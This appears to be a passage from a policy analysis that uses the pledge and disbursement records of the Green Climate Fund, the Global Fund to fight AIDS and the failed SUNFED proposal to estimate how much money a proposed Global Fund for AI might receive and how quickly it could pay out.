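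The Trump administration cancelled about $4 billion in outstanding US pledges to the Green Climate Fund in early 2025. No other country had cancelled a pledge to the fund, according to e-mc2.gr's *After US cuts cash, Green Climate Fund head urges others*. Across three funding rounds, donors had pledged $30.0 billion and deposited $23.8 billion, or 79 per cent, according to Climate Funds Update (2026), which tracks climate finance. Some of the rest is not due yet, because the third round runs until 2027. But donors still had to confirm $869 million of their pledges for that round, according to another Climate Funds Update briefing (2026).

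Donors can cut a pledge even after signing an agreement. In the summer of 2026, civil society observers said that a donor to the Green Climate Fund had made a "massive cut" to a signed pledge. They said this was unprecedented in that fund's history and that no policy allowed for it (GCF Observer Network's *Intervention on Status of GCF Resources, Portfolio, and Pipeline* (2026)).

If donors pledged the full $3 billion to the Global Fund for AI, it might receive between $2.4 billion and $2.9 billion, based on these records. I would expect the lower end, given how donors have behaved since 2025.

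### How long did countries wait?

The AIDS fund made its first payment, of $1 million, 20 months after Annan's speech and 11 months after its legal founding, though Chirac said it was "set up in record time". The Wall Street Journal's *Global Fund to Fight Illnesses Issues Checks to Three Nations* (2002) reported that the first cheques were for Ghana, Haiti and Tanzania. A $12 million malaria grant to Tanzania had stalled the month before because the finance ministry wanted the money in its own account and the fund refused.

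The UN's Advisory Body hoped that an AI fund could pay for its first projects within six months of being set up, and the United Nations wrote in 2025 that the fund could be designed for "rapid disbursement". The AIDS fund took almost a year to pay for its first projects, even though it had a large budget, strong political support and nearly 400 applications within weeks of its first call. An AI fund might be quicker if it asked existing UN bodies to run its first projects, because it could use their accounts and staff.

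Later payments were also slow. By the end of 2004, only $0.9 billion of the AIDS fund's $3.3 billion had reached recipients. The fund would not sign a grant until it held the full amount, so that it could keep its promises even if donors stopped paying. Some observers thought this left too much money idle, but a country hiring university teachers on three-year contracts would welcome the caution.

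### How far can four cases go?

Four cases are too few to show what makes a fund succeed. The two that raised money fastest both had a health emergency, American support and the backing of the largest economies, so they can't show which of the three mattered most. They also raised it in easier times for aid. According to preliminary OECD figures that the AIDS fund cites, aid from the main donor governments fell by 23.1 per cent in 2025, more than the OECD had forecast.

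A bigger difficulty is that all four funds were actually set up. The comparison leaves out proposals that failed, many of which may have looked just like the Green Climate Fund after ten months.

The Special United Nations Fund for Economic Development (SUNFED) never opened. In 1953, a UN committee of experts proposed that it give poor countries grants and cheap loans for projects such as roads, schools and power stations. It was to start once at least 30 governments had pledged a total of $250 million, roughly $3 billion in today's money. Developing countries campaigned for it for years and had plenty of votes in the General Assembly. But the United States and Britain did not want to pay for a fund in which they would have no more say than anyone else, and the sum was out of reach without them.

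The campaign still led the General Assembly to create a smaller Special Fund in 1958 for surveys, training and other preparatory work. This fund later became part of UNDP. In 1960, donors set up the International Development Association to make cheap loans to poor countries. They put it in the World Bank, where countries that pay more have more votes.
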